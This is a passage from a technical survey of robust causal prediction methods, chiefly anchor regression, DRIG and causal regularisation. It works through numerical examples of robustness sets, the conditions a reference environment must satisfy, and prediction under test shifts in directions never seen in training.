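where μ_e is the mean of A_e. Anchor regression multiplies only the second part by γ, so the two methods coincide if all shifts are fixed.

The difference is largest when there are few environments and many covariates. A single mean shift adds one protected direction. But a random shift that moves all covariates, without exact linear relations among them, has a full-rank covariance matrix, so one shifted environment is enough for DRIG to protect every direction.

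Take the earlier case of two covariates, one environment that moves both up by 1, equal weights and γ = 1,000. Suppose the shift also includes independent random variation with variance 0.1 in each covariate. With μ = (1, 1), the bounds are

- anchor regression: 0.05I + 500μμᵀ
- DRIG: 50I + 500μμᵀ

When a test environment shifts only the first covariate, anchor regression's bound covers displacements of up to 0.32, while DRIG's covers up to 9.8.

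Variance shifts help only with the covariates they affect. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two covariates, where an unshifted covariate stays unprotected at any value of γ until another environment shifts it.

### Comparing the robustness sets

Writing the earlier methods in DRIG notation makes them easier to compare. In the table, μ_e is the mean of ε_e, which equals the mean shift when the unshifted noise has mean zero.

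| Method | Upper bound on E[vvᵀ] |
|---|---|
| Reference least squares | S_0 |
| Pooled least squares | Σ_e w_eS_e |
| Anchor regression | Σ_e w_e[Cov(ε_e) + γμ_eμ_eᵀ] |
| Group DRO | S_m, if environment m has the largest second moment |
| DRIG | S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(S_e − S_0) |
| Causal coefficient | None for the covariates, a fixed limit on the response noise |

The next table applies these methods to the running example, with γ = 5 for anchor regression and DRIG. The right-hand columns give the error under covariate shifts with second moment m, where m = 3.125 is DRIG's bound and m = 12.5 is ten times the second moment in the second environment.

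| Method | Coefficient | M | m = 0 | m = 3.125 | m = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference least squares | 2.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Pooled least squares | 2.31 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression | 2.24 | 1.125 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DRIG | 2.12 | 3.125 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

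DRIG has a smaller error than the causal coefficient until m reaches 7.25. At m = 12.5, four times DRIG's bound, its error is only 8% higher than the causal coefficient's. Without any shift, DRIG's error is 19% higher than that of reference least squares.

The gap between anchor regression and DRIG in this table is partly due to scale. Anchor regression with γ = 21 has the same bound as DRIG, 3.125, and gives the same coefficient. With a single covariate, all methods that reach the same M yield the same predictor. With several covariates, the bounds can have different shapes, and then no choice of γ makes the two methods agree.

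### Group DRO and the role of the weights

If one environment has the largest second moment, it also has the largest error for every β, so group DRO reduces to least squares in that environment. Group DRO has no strength parameter, so it protects against the worst shift in the training data but not against larger ones.

If no environment dominates, Shen and colleagues consider the robustness set of group DRO unclear, though its solution is still the least-squares predictor for some mixture of the training environments. In the two-covariate example from the discussion of REx, each of two environments shifts one covariate. With an unshifted environment added, the group DRO coefficients exceed β* by 0.33 on each covariate, while those of DRIG with equal weights and γ = 5 exceed it by 0.19. Under a test shift of the first covariate with second moment 10, group DRO has an error of 1.67 and DRIG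 has an error of 1.05.

DRIG averages over environments, so it does not always protect more than group DRO. The bound depends on γ and the weights only through the products γw_e. If environment m dominates, γ ≥ 1/w_m guarantees that DRIG's set contains group DRO's, but a smaller γ may not. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted environments are unshifted and the tenth has a shift with second moment 1.25. With γ = 5, DRIG's bound is 0.625, half of group DRO's. The same γ can therefore give very different amounts of protection in different collections of environments.

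When there is no information about the test environment, Shen and colleagues suggest using equal weights or weights proportional to sample size, and having the analyst choose γ based on knowledge of the subject. They also propose ways to choose the weights and γ from test data.

### Does DRIG's set always contain anchor regression's?

Shen and colleagues state that it does. Subtracting anchor regression's bound from DRIG's, for the same γ and weights, leaves

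(γ − 1)[Σ_e w_eCov(ε_e) − S_0].

For γ > 1, the inclusion therefore holds exactly when S_0 ⪯ Σ_e w_eCov(ε_e). This condition is met if the reference is unshifted with mean-zero noise and the other environments add independent shifts, because such shifts can only increase the covariance. So the claim is correct in the running example and in the basic model of this report.

But their theorem assumes less about the reference. It requires only that S_0 ⪯ S_e for every environment, and a large mean shift elsewhere can satisfy this even if the reference has the larger variance. Suppose the covariate noise has variance 1, the reference adds a random shift with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other environment adds a fixed shift of 2. The second moments of the covariate noise are then 2 and 5, so the assumption holds. With equal weights, the bounds are

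- DRIG: 2 + 1.5γ
- anchor regression: 1.5 + 2γ

The bounds for DRIG and anchor regression both equal 3.5 at γ = 1. At γ = 5 they are 9.5 and 11.5 respectively, so anchor regression has the larger set. DRIG loses part of the mean shift because it subtracts the reference's variance, whereas anchor regression uses only the squared means. The proof in the paper's appendix derives anchor regression's bound but does not establish the inclusion.

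DRIG and anchor regression give similar coefficients in this example, 2.05 and 2.04 respectively. For γ < 1, the inclusion reverses even with an unshifted reference. At γ = 0 in the running example, anchor regression still allows M = 0.5, while DRIG allows no shift.

### Shifts in the response

Suppose an environment also adds a shift D_e to the response:

Y_e = β*ᵀX_e + ξ + D_e.

If the shifts are independent of the noise, the error of β* + u is

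uᵀ(Σ_η + E[A_eA_eᵀ])u − 2uᵀ(Σ_ηξ + E[A_eD_e]) + σ_ξ² + E[D_e²].

At u = 0 this equals σ_ξ² + E[D_e²], so the causal coefficient no longer has the same error in every environment. If A_e and D_e are correlated, the covariates carry information about the response's shift that the causal coefficient does not use.

Shen and colleagues add such a shift to the second environment of the running example. The covariate shift still has second moment 1.25, the response shift has second moment 0.06, and E[AD] is 0.15. DRIG with γ = 5 gives 2.21, and its limit as γ → ∞ is 2.12. The table shows errors in test environments where all three moments are k times as large.

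| Coefficient | Error | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 (reference least squares) | 0.75 + 0.223k | 0.97 | 2.98 |
| 2.21 (DRIG, γ = 5) | 0.83 + 0.053k | 0.89 | 1.36 |
| 2.12 (DRIG, γ → ∞) | 0.89 + 0.042k | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 2.00 (causal coefficient) | 1.00 + 0.060k | 1.06 | 1.60 |

The causal coefficient does worse than both versions of DRIG at every k. All the errors grow without bound, because no predictor can remove the part of the response's shift that is unrelated to the covariates.

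### The bias of the limit

With an unshifted reference and covariate shifts in every direction, the limit of DRIG as γ → ∞ is

β_∞ = β* + (Σ_e w_eE[A_eA_eᵀ])⁻¹ Σ_e w_eE[A_eD_e].

The second term is the bias relative to the causal coefficient. It is zero if the response does not shift, or if the average product of its shifts and the covariates' shifts is zero. Independent shifts still have a nonzero average product when both have nonzero means, as with the fixed increase in Y that biased the causal Dantzig.

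If the covariates and the response shift in the same direction in one environment and in opposite directions in another, the products may cancel in the weighted sum even though neither is zero. DRIG then still reaches β*, while a method that requires equal gradients in all environments would reject β*.

When the bias is zero but the response has shifted, the worst-case error still grows without limit as γ → ∞, because DRIG's set then allows ever larger shifts in the response. Shen and colleagues prove that β* remains the minimax solution for a different set, which allows covariate shifts of any size but caps the second moment of the response noise.

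A further source of bias arises when Y causes a covariate, since a shift in Y then moves the covariate too. Suppose the only covariate is an effect of the response, X = Y + ε, so that its causal coefficient is zero. If the second environment adds independent shifts with mean zero to both, with variance 1 for Y and q for X, then

β_∞ = 1/(1 + q).

This is 0.5 for q = 1 and 0.1 for q = 9. The limit approaches the causal coefficient only if the covariate's own shift is much stronger than the response's.

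Measurement error that varies between environments has a similar effect. Suppose the second environment of the running example also records X with independent error of variance 0.5. When the model is written in terms of the recorded X, an error e adds e to the covariate and subtracts 2e from the response noise. The limit becomes 2.5/1.75, or 1.43. DRIG therefore adapts to the mixture of real shifts in X and measurement error in the training environments, but it cannot determine whether test environments will have the same mixture.

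### Shifts in hidden variables

A shift in a hidden variable appears in several noise terms at once. In the running example, H enters both η and ξ with weight 1/√2, so a shift in H with second moment h contributes h/2 to each of E[A²], E[AD] and E[D²]. If the second environment keeps its covariate shift and H also receives an independent shift with mean zero, the limit is

β_∞ = 2 + (h/2)/(1.25 + h/2).

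For h = 1 this is 2.29, the value that the causal Dantzig returned when the variance of H doubled. It is a wrong estimate of β*, but it can still predict better than the causal coefficient. In test environments with the same mixture of shifts at k times the size, its error is 0.80 + 0.36k, compared with 1 + 0.5k for the causal coefficient. If the test environment shifts only the covariate, the estimate's error is 0.80 + 0.08m, and the causal coefficient is better once m exceeds 2.5.

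DRIG's guarantee concerns the kinds of shift in the training data, including how much of each kind came from the covariates, the response and hidden variables.

Shen and colleagues also bound the bias when a few hidden variables each affect many covariates. Under several further conditions, including small causal effects among the observed variables, the bound is proportional to the size of the shifts in the hidden variables and the response, divided by the strength of the weakest covariate shift.

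Bias also remains if some covariates never shift. Suppose two covariates have uncorrelated noise, each with confounding bias 0.5, and the training environments shift only the first. As γ → ∞, DRIG removes the bias from the first coefficient and leaves it in the second. Leaving it there reduces prediction error as long as the second covariate stays unshifted.

### Continuous anchors and nonlinear predictors

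DRIG needs discrete environments, but Shen and colleagues also give a version that includes a continuous anchor, such as a dose. In each environment, this version subtracts from X and Y their expected values given the anchor. It then applies DRIG to what remains and adds λ times the average squared mean of the residual given the anchor. The parameter γ controls protection against differences between environments, and λ controls protection against shifts that act through the anchor.

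The original objective also makes sense for nonlinear predictors, since it only compares expected errors. However, the derivation of the robustness set no longer applies, because the residual is not a linear function of the noise. Shen and colleagues tested the nonlinear version on simulated data in which the observed covariate was a cube root or another smooth transformation of a variable that followed the linear model. DRIG with cubic polynomials and γ = 5 had the lowest errors of the methods they compared. In the cube-root case, linear DRIG did much worse than the polynomial version, so robustness to shifts did not make up for a poor choice of function.

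### Causal regularisation without a reference

DRIG and the original causal regularisation require one environment to be less shifted than the others. Berarducci and colleagues remove this requirement for two environments. Let G be the difference between the environments' second moments of X, and Z the difference between their values of E[XY]. The difference between their errors is a quadratic in β with matrix G. If each environment is more shifted than the other in some direction, G has eigenvalues of both signs, and the quadratic has a saddle point instead of a minimum.

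Their solution replaces every eigenvalue of G by its absolute value. Call the new matrix |G|, and let β̃ solve Gβ = Z, the equation of the causal Dantzig. The estimator minimises

(R_0(β) + R_1(β))/2 + (λ/2)(β − β̃)ᵀ|G|(β − β̃).

The penalty has its minimum where the original difference has its saddle point. When one environment dominates, |G| equals G up to sign, and the estimator with penalty weight λ is the same as DRIG with equal weights and γ = 1 + λ.

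DRIG and causal regularisation differ when neither environment dominates. In the two-covariate example without the unshifted environment, pooled least squares has equal errors in both environments. The general form of DRIG therefore returns this predictor for every γ ≥ 1, as REx does at any penalty strength. In causal regularisation, |G| is the identity matrix, so the bound becomes M = 0.5(1 + λ)I. With λ = 4, the excess over β* falls from 0.33 to 0.14 on each covariate, and approaches zero as λ grows.

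In a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues with shifts on different covariates, the estimates also approached the causal coefficients. The anchor regression estimates did not, because a single difference in means cannot determine two coefficients.

The objective equals the worst-case error over the set defined by the earlier bound on joint second moments, but this set can exclude one of the training environments. At β̃ the penalty is zero, so the worst-case error there is the average of the two training errors for every λ. If those errors differ, the environment with the larger error lies outside the set. For example, adding independent response noise with variance 0.6 to the second environment of the running example gives errors of 1 and 1.6 at β = 2, while the worst-case error over the set is 1.3. DRIG's set contains the second environment for γ ≥ 2, although the two methods give the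 same coefficients.

As λ → ∞, the estimator approaches β̃, which need not equal the causal coefficients. In one of their simulations, Y = X₁ + H + noise, where the hidden variable H also affects X₁. X₂ is an effect of Y, and the second environment shifts both covariates and the response. The causal coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0, but the estimated limit is 0.44 and −0.92 because X₂ tracks the large shifts in Y.

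Their theorem on when the limit is causal assumes that the expected response given its direct causes is the same linear function in every environment, and that the product of covariates and causal residual has the same expectation in every environment. The proof uses only the second assumption and the invertibility of G. The first assumption fails in the running example, where the expected response in the reference is 2.5x instead of 2x, but the limit is still 2.

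Berarducci and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, minimising the penalty term on held-out data. In the population, this term can only fall as λ increases, so apart from sampling error the criterion always selects the largest λ. In both of their simulations with shifts on the covariates alone, it selected 30, the largest value tested. The criterion measures how precisely the data determine β̃, not how large a shift is likely.

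They also applied the method to a light experiment with known causes, using 1,378 pairs of environments. In the 857 pairs where cross-validation chose a positive λ, the analysis correctly excluded 68% of non-causes, up from 64% with least squares, and still found about 64% of the causes. On single-cell gene data with the full training sample, pooled least squares predicted better than causal regularisation in about 75% of the test environments.

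## What the reference environment must satisfy (2023 to 2026)

An analyst observes neither the shifts A_e nor the noise η, only their sum X_e. Its second moment is

E[X_eX_eᵀ] = Σ_η + M_e, with M_e = E[A_eA_eᵀ].

In the second environment of the running example, the noise variance and the shift's second moment add up to 2.25. The noise could have variance 1 and the shift second moment 1.25, or the noise could have variance 2.25 with no shift. Comparing this environment with another gives only the difference between their shifts, because subtracting one matrix from the other cancels Σ_η and leaves M_1 − M_0. Finding the size of a shift from this difference requires an assumption about M_0, the second moment of the shift in the reference environment.

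### An unshifted reference

The strictest assumption is A_0 = 0, which Kostin and colleagues make for their main results. Then M_0 = 0, and the difference between an environment and the reference equals that environment's M_e. The bound M = γ Σ_e w_eM_e therefore applies to test shifts measured from zero. The assumption is plausible for untreated samples in a gene experiment, but a collection of hospitals has no obvious unshifted member.

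If the reference has a shift of its own, DRIG's bound on the second moment of the test shift becomes

M = M_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(M_e − M_0).

The table shows the effect in the running example with γ = 5, when the reference has an independent random shift with mean zero.

| Second moment of the reference's shift | Bound M | Coefficient at γ = 5 | Limit as γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.125 | 2.12 | 2 |
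| 0.5 | 2.375 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.625 | 2.19 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

A shifted reference reduces the protection a given γ provides, but the limit is still β* as long as the second environment is more shifted than the reference. When both shifts have the same second moment, γ has no effect.

### A reference that every environment dominates

The later version of the DRIG paper by Shen and colleagues allows a shifted reference, provided that S_0 ⪯ S_e for every environment e, where S_e is the second moment of all the noise terms, including shifts. The robustness theorem then holds exactly, but its guarantee is relative to the reference. In the second row of the table, for example, DRIG protects against a shift with second moment 1.875 on top of the reference's own 0.5.

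The noise terms are unobserved, but the condition is still checkable. Let V_e = (X_e, Y_e) be the vector of observed variables. In a linear system, V_e is a fixed invertible matrix times the noise vector. Every linear combination of the observed variables is therefore a linear combination of the noise terms, and vice versa. Hence S_0 ⪯ S_e holds exactly when

E[V_0V_0ᵀ] ⪯ E[V_eV_eᵀ],

and checking this does not require the causal coefficients. Equivalently, every linear predictor has its smallest expected squared error in the reference.

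In the running example, E[X²], E[XY] and E[Y²] are 1, 2.5 and 7 in the reference and 2.25, 5 and 12 in the second environment. Subtracting the reference moments from those of the second environment gives the matrix with rows (1.25, 2.5) and (2.5, 5). Its eigenvalues are 6.25 and 0, so the condition only just holds.

### Sampling error in the check

When environments shift only the covariates, the residual Y − β*ᵀX has the same variance in all of them, so the difference matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. In a sample, the corresponding eigenvalue can be positive or negative. With large samples from the running example, the sample matrices pass the check only about half the time, even though the condition holds. Adding a second covariate that neither environment shifts creates another zero eigenvalue, and with normal noise the pass rate falls to about 15%.

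A practical check therefore has to tolerate slightly negative eigenvalues. With 100 observations per environment, the smallest eigenvalue in the running example has a standard error of about 0.04, so an estimate of −0.03 would be no evidence against domination.

The environments are often easier to rank from the covariates alone. The difference in E[X²] is 1.25 with a standard error of 0.35, so a sample is very unlikely to rank them wrongly. But if the reference had its own shift with second moment 1, the difference would be 0.25 with a standard error of 0.42, and a sample would rank them wrongly about 28% of the time.

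The same near-singularity affects the finite-sample theorem for DRIG. Its required sample size grows with 1/τ², where τ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_e w_eE[V_eV_eᵀ] − (1 − 1/γ)E[V_0V_0ᵀ].

In the running example with γ = 5, τ is 0.03, and the theorem requires at least about 40 million observations per environment. The actual standard error with 100 observations is 0.10, so the theorem is far too pessimistic here.

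### What goes wrong without domination

The two covariates from the discussion of REx each have noise of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with ξ. This time the reference environment shifts the second covariate with second moment 1, and the other environment shifts the first with second moment 2. The second-moment matrices of the covariates are then diag(1, 2) and diag(3, 1), and neither dominates the other.

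Suppose the analyst uses environment 0 as a fixed reference, with equal weights. With u = β − β* as before, the DRIG objective is

(1 + γ)u₁² + (2 − γ/2)u₂² − u₁ − u₂ + 1.

The table gives its minimum for several values of γ.

| γ | u₁ | u₂ | Minimum of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3.8 | 0.10 | 5.00 | −1.55 |
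| above 4 | none | none | none |

Once γ exceeds 4, the coefficient of u₂² is negative, and the objective falls without limit as u₂ grows. Even below that value, increasing γ moves the second coefficient away from β*, because the objective subtracts the reference's larger variation in that covariate. At about γ = 3.47, the minimum becomes negative, which is impossible for an expected squared error. From there on, the matrix that should bound the test noise is no longer positive semidefinite, so the robustness set is empty. Using the other environment as the reference does not help, because that objective has no minimum once γ exceeds 3.

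DRIG's general definition avoids the collapse by using the smallest error over all environments in place of the reference error. For two environments with equal weights and γ ≥ 1, the objective becomes

(R_0 + R_1)/2 + ((γ − 1)/2)|R_1 − R_0|.

This is never below the pooled error, so it always has a minimum. But it is the larger of two quadratics, and in this example one of them stops being convex when γ exceeds 3. Above a γ of about 15, the objective has two local minima:

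- u = (0.24, 0.34), where the objective is 0.71
- u = (−0.04, 0.06), where it is 0.99

The result of a gradient method can then depend on where it starts. Shen and colleagues report that gradient descent was reliable in their numerical experiments.

Having a minimum does not guarantee extra protection either. For every γ above about 1.07, the global minimum is (0.24, 0.34), close to the pooled least-squares solution of (0.25, 0.33). The two environments have equal errors there, so a larger penalty on their difference does not move the minimum. The other local minimum is much closer to β*, but its objective value is higher. Causal regularisation, by contrast, moves both coefficients towards β* as its penalty grows.

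### Domination by the weighted average

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, in *Robust and causal-oriented prediction models from heterogeneous data*, a poster on DRIG, keep the reference fixed and ask for less. Individual environments need not dominate it, provided their weighted average does:

Σ_e w_eM_e ⪰ M_0,

where the shifts may also include shifts in the response. This is enough for the robustness theorem, because the proof uses only the combined matrix S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(S_e − S_0). If the weighted difference is positive semidefinite, the combined matrix is too, for every γ ≥ 0.

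Adding a third environment with covariate second moments diag(1, 4) would fix the failed example. With equal weights, the average difference from the reference is diag(2/3, 1/3), so the objective has a minimum at every γ. With γ = 5, the solution is u = (0.12, 0.14). The second environment still doesn't dominate the reference because it has smaller variation in the second covariate, but the third environment more than compensates for this.

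Whether this condition holds depends on the weights. Here the third environment must have at least half the weight of the second, so weighting by sample size could violate the condition if the third environment has few samples.

If every environment dominates the reference, the robustness set contains environment e whenever γ ≥ 1/w_e. Without full domination, this bound may not be enough. In the example, it gives γ ≥ 3 for the third environment, but the set contains that environment only when γ ≥ 6, because the second environment's deficit offsets part of the third's shift.

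The fixed reference also matters because the second environment has the smallest error for some predictors. If the objective used the smallest error instead, it would therefore stop being convex above γ = 2.25.

The poster bounds the test shift by γ times the weighted average difference, without the term M_0. This is correct if the reference is unshifted, or if one counts the test shift as an addition to the reference's own shift.

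### A group of small environments

The appendix to the later DRIG paper replaces the single reference environment with a group. It assumes that some environments form a "small" group such that every environment outside the group dominates every member, and the weighted average of all environments also dominates every member. The members need not be comparable with one another. Like full domination, both conditions can be checked from observed second moments.

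These two properties are the condition from the previous section that makes the general DRIG objective convex for γ ≥ 1. The smallest error always belongs to a member of the group, and the second property makes each member's quadratic convex. The same argument applies to sample matrices with both properties.

Convexity ensures that any local minimum is global, but does not by itself say which shifts the solution guards against. For that, treat a member ē as a fixed reference and find the coefficient that minimises its objective. If ē also has the smallest error in the group at that coefficient, the coefficient is the DRIG solution, and it minimises the worst-case error over

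E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S_ē + γ Σ_e w_e(S_e − S_ē),

where v is the test environment's noise vector. The proof takes one line. For γ ≥ 1 the DRIG objective is at least as large as ē's objective everywhere, and the two are equal at the point where ē's objective is smallest.

As printed, the theorem by Shen and colleagues also requires ē's objective to have the smallest minimum in the group. This condition is a mistake, because if ē has the smallest error at its own solution, its objective has the largest minimum. For γ > 1, both conditions can hold only if all the minima are equal.

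An example with one covariate shows the difference. Take the noise of the running example and let three equally weighted environments add independent shifts with mean zero to X and Y:

| Environment | Second moment of the shift in X | Second moment of the shift in Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 1 |

Environments a and b form the small group. With γ = 4, using a as the reference gives a coefficient of 2.12 and a minimum of 1.78, while using b gives a coefficient of 2.18 and a minimum of 2.65. Environment b has the smaller error at both coefficients, so it is the reference and the DRIG solution is 2.18, even though b has the larger minimum.

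DRIG selects b as the reference, even though the covariate is shifted in b and not in a, because the noisier response in a raises the error there. This choice reduces the protection by lowering the bound on the covariate shift from 3.33 to 1.83. An analyst who knows that the covariate in a is unshifted would do better to fix a as the reference.

Shen and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of three environments with nine covariates and γ = 4. None had a single dominated reference, all had a small group of two, and 3,480 reportedly satisfied the theorem's conditions. With random matrices, the two conditions as printed would almost never both hold, so they presumably checked a different version of them.

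If no member has the smallest error at its own solution, the DRIG solution lies where the errors of two or more members are equal. Because the objective is convex, this solution is still a robust predictor, but its reference matrix is a weighted mixture of the members' second moments. The weights depend on the data and γ, so the analyst doesn't know the robustness set in advance.

Shen and colleagues also prove an approximate guarantee that does not require a small group. Let K₁ be the second-moment matrix S_e with the smallest spectral norm (largest eigenvalue), and let K₂ be the matrix of largest norm that every S_e dominates. Under further conditions, the worst-case error of the DRIG solution over the set built from K₁ exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times γ‖K₁ − K₂‖. A narrow failure of domination therefore adds little error at moderate γ, but the bound grows with γ.

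### Any environment as the reference

Kostin and colleagues show in an appendix that any environment can serve as the reference if one measures test shifts relative to it. The analyst subtracts the chosen environment's mean from all the data and treats its random shift as part of the noise. The noise covariance becomes Σ_η + Cov(A_ref), and the relative shift of environment e is

Cov(A_e) − Cov(A_ref) + (μ_e − μ_ref)(μ_e − μ_ref)ᵀ.

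This matrix can have negative eigenvalues. The training distributions still determine the robust predictor if the test shift, measured from the reference, stays within the directions of these relative shifts.

In the running example, the second environment could be the reference. The noise variance becomes 2, and a predictor that guards against an additional shift with second moment 1.25 has the coefficient 2 + 0.5/3.25 = 2.15. Adding an independent shift to the second environment cannot produce the original reference, which has less variance. But the error in the original reference is below the robust risk, so including a less noisy test environment does not raise the worst-case risk.

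The absolute size of the shift is unknown because the data cannot separate noise from shift in the reference environment's variance. A bound of 1.25 therefore only means 1.25 beyond that environment. Changing the reference changes the set of test distributions, even if the bound stays the same.

Kostin and colleagues collect the directions separately for each environment, which can retain information that DRIG's weighted sum loses. Suppose one environment shifts a covariate more than the reference does and another shifts it less by the same amount. With equal weights, the two differences cancel in DRIG's sum, but a causal Dantzig estimate from either environment paired with the reference would still recover the coefficient.

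If no environment is clearly unshifted, the safest choice for DRIG is a fixed reference that the weighted average dominates by more than sampling error in the covariates that matter. An environment with a small prediction error may just have a less noisy response, as the example with a and b showed. If no environment meets this condition, as in the hospital data in a later section, the analyst can use causal regularisation when there are two environments, or keep γ moderate.

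### Which directions stay protected

Shen and colleagues describe the directions that DRIG protects with increasing strength as the column space of the weighted difference. For shifts in the covariates this matrix is

U = Σ_e w_e(M_e − M_0).

The difference could in principle contain directions in which no environment other than the reference has shifted. Domination rules this out.

To see why, take a direction u in which none of the other environments shifts, so that M_eu = 0 for each of them. Then

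uᵀUu = −(1 − w_0)uᵀM_0u,

which cannot be positive. If the weighted average dominates the reference, uᵀUu cannot be negative either, so it is zero. Since U is positive semidefinite, it follows that Uu = 0. The protected directions therefore lie inside the span of the other environments' shifts.

The failed example shows why domination is needed. In it, only the reference shifts the second covariate, and U is diag(1, −0.5) when the weights are equal. The second covariate's direction is in the column space, but its diagonal entry is negative, so increasing γ reduces protection in that direction.

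The lemma gives only an inclusion. If both environments shift a covariate with the same variance and mean, then M_1 − M_0 = 0 and there is no protection against shifts beyond those already in the training data. In the last row of the first table, both environments have a shift with second moment 1.25, and the coefficient stays at 2.22 for every γ. Its error grows without limit as the test shift grows, even though the covariate has shifted in both training environments.

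DRIG also cannot use the contrast between an environment with a random shift and one with a fixed shift of the same second moment. It compares only second moments, whereas anchor regression can use the difference in means.

### Synthetic environments from one distribution

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a method for data from a single environment, where there is nothing to compare the reference with. They assume

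Y = g₀(X) + ε,

where g₀ is the causal prediction function and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g₀(X). The noise may depend on other parts of X. The covariates can therefore include effects of Y, and hidden variables can confound covariates that g₀ does not use. A single distribution cannot show whether the equation is causal, so that part of the assumption is untestable.

The method creates synthetic environments by reweighting the observations, using weights that depend only on a candidate function's predicted value g(X). Reweighting changes how common each predicted value is, but not the distribution of Y given that value. The expected squared error therefore stays the same under all such weights exactly when the mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. The causal function g₀ has this property because its residual ε is independent of g₀(X).

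Checking every possible weighting would be impractical, but Yang and colleagues prove that a simple family is enough. For each threshold s, keep only the observations with g(X) ≤ s and compare their average error with the overall one. Write R = (Y − g(X))² for the squared error and P_g for the distribution of g(X). The penalty squares each discrepancy and averages over thresholds:

T(g) = ∫ (E[R·1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[R]·P(g(X) ≤ s))² dP_g(s).

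This is a Cramér–von Mises criterion, a standard way of measuring the distance between two distribution functions.

The estimator minimises E[R] + λT(g). For finite λ, this objective corresponds to a regularised worst-case error over reweightings based on the predictions. As λ → ∞, only functions with constant error across predicted values remain. There can be many such functions, so Yang and colleagues add an orthogonality condition under which g₀ has the smallest error among them. Under this condition and some regularity conditions, they prove the estimator is consistent, derive an explicit convergence rate, and give a goodness-of-fit test for constant error.

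The reference data in the running example do not meet the assumptions because ξ is correlated with 2X. At the causal coefficient, the expected squared residual given X = x is 0.75 + 0.25x². It averages 1.38 over observations with x below −1, compared with 1 overall. At the least-squares coefficient of 2.5, the expected squared residual is 0.75 at every x. The method returns 2.5 for every λ because that coefficient has both the smallest expected squared residual and a penalty of zero.

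Jointly normal data cause the same problem even without confounding. The least-squares residual is then independent of the covariates, so least squares has constant error. In the earlier example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the method would keep X₂ if all the noise were normal, even though the causal function satisfies the independence assumption.

In simulations that met their structural assumption, the method recovered g₀ and stayed accurate when interventions changed variables downstream of Y.

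Under hidden confounding, synthetic environments made by reweighting do not replace a shifted one, because reweighting cannot reproduce the change that an additive shift causes in the distribution of Y given X. When several real environments are available, Yang and colleagues therefore compute the penalty within each environment and add it to the DRIG objective, which compares environments. On single-cell gene data, this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most of the settings they tested. The DRIG part of the combined method's guarantee still requires a reference environment that every environment dominates.

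## Test shifts in directions never seen in training (2021 to 2026)

Anchor regression and DRIG protect a predictor only against shifts in directions in which the training environments also shifted. For example, a new hospital may order a laboratory test under rules that no training hospital used, which shifts a covariate that never shifted in training. Kostin and colleagues ask how well any method can predict after such a shift.

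With an unshifted reference, the seen directions S are the span of the training shifts, which is the range of Σ_e M_e. The unseen directions are those orthogonal to S, so any unseen direction δ satisfies δᵀA_e = 0 in every training environment. With an arbitrary reference, the training shifts are measured relative to it.

### What the training data determine

With an unshifted reference, the causal Dantzig's equation for environment e is

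E[X_eY_e] − E[X_0Y_0] = M_eβ*.

These equations determine β^S, the projection of β* onto the seen directions. They contain nothing about the rest of β*, and no other feature of the training data does either. To see this, take any unseen δ and rewrite the response equation:

Y_e = β*ᵀX_e + ξ = (β* + δ)ᵀX_e + (ξ − δᵀη).

The two sides are equal because δᵀX_e = δᵀη when the shift has no component along δ. The right-hand side is a second model of the same form, with causal coefficient β* + δ and response noise ξ − δᵀη. Both models produce the same data in every training environment, so a larger sample can't distinguish them.

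This example uses the two covariates from the discussion of REx, with β* = (1, 1). Their noises are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with ξ. The two equally weighted environments are an unshifted reference and one that shifts only the first covariate, using the shift from the running example, which has second moment 1.25.

Least squares in the reference environment gives (1.5, 1.5). Comparing the environments shows that the first causal coefficient is 1. For the second covariate, the data determine only that its causal coefficient b and its noise covariance with ξ sum to 1.5. The true values are b = 1 and a covariance of 0.5, but b = 1.5 with no confounding fits equally well, and so does b = 0, where the whole association is spurious.

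The second covariate varies in the training data over the full range of its noise, but none of that variation comes from an outside shift, and all of it may be confounded.

### When the robust predictor is still determined

If the test shift also stays within S, then δᵀA = 0 in the test environment too, and the same rewriting applies. All models that fit the training data then imply the same test distribution, and therefore the same robust risk and robust predictor.

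In the example, DRIG with γ = 5 allows a shift of the first covariate with second moment 3.125 and no shift of the second covariate. The robust predictor's first coefficient is 1 + 0.5/4.125 = 1.12, and its second is b + (1.5 − b) = 1.5 for any b.

Now let the second covariate shift as well, with second moment 1. The best second coefficient becomes

b + (1.5 − b)/2 = 0.75 + b/2,

which depends on b. The robust predictor is now only partially identified, because the training distributions narrow it down to a set of values.

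### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues write the bound on the test shift's second moment as

M = γM_seen + γ'RRᵀ.

The matrix M_seen covers only the seen directions and can be, for instance, the weighted average of the training shifts' second moments. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unseen directions the analyst wants to guard against, and γ' is the second moment allowed along each of them.

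A bound of this form cannot link seen and unseen directions. In the example, a fixed test shift of (1, 1) moves both covariates together. To contain that shift, a bound that treats the two directions equally must allow a second moment of 2 in each. The user then also protects against shifts that move the covariates in opposite directions.

Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk of a predictor β as its largest robust risk over all models that fit the training data. This target exists whether or not the training data determine the robust risk. Earlier work mostly either assumed that they do or counted the cases where they don't as failures.

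Without further assumptions this is infinite, because b in the example could be any number. The analyst therefore supplies a bound C on the length of β*. Write the causal coefficient of a candidate model as β^S + α, where α is its unseen part. Since the two parts are perpendicular, the bound means that α has length at most

C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²).

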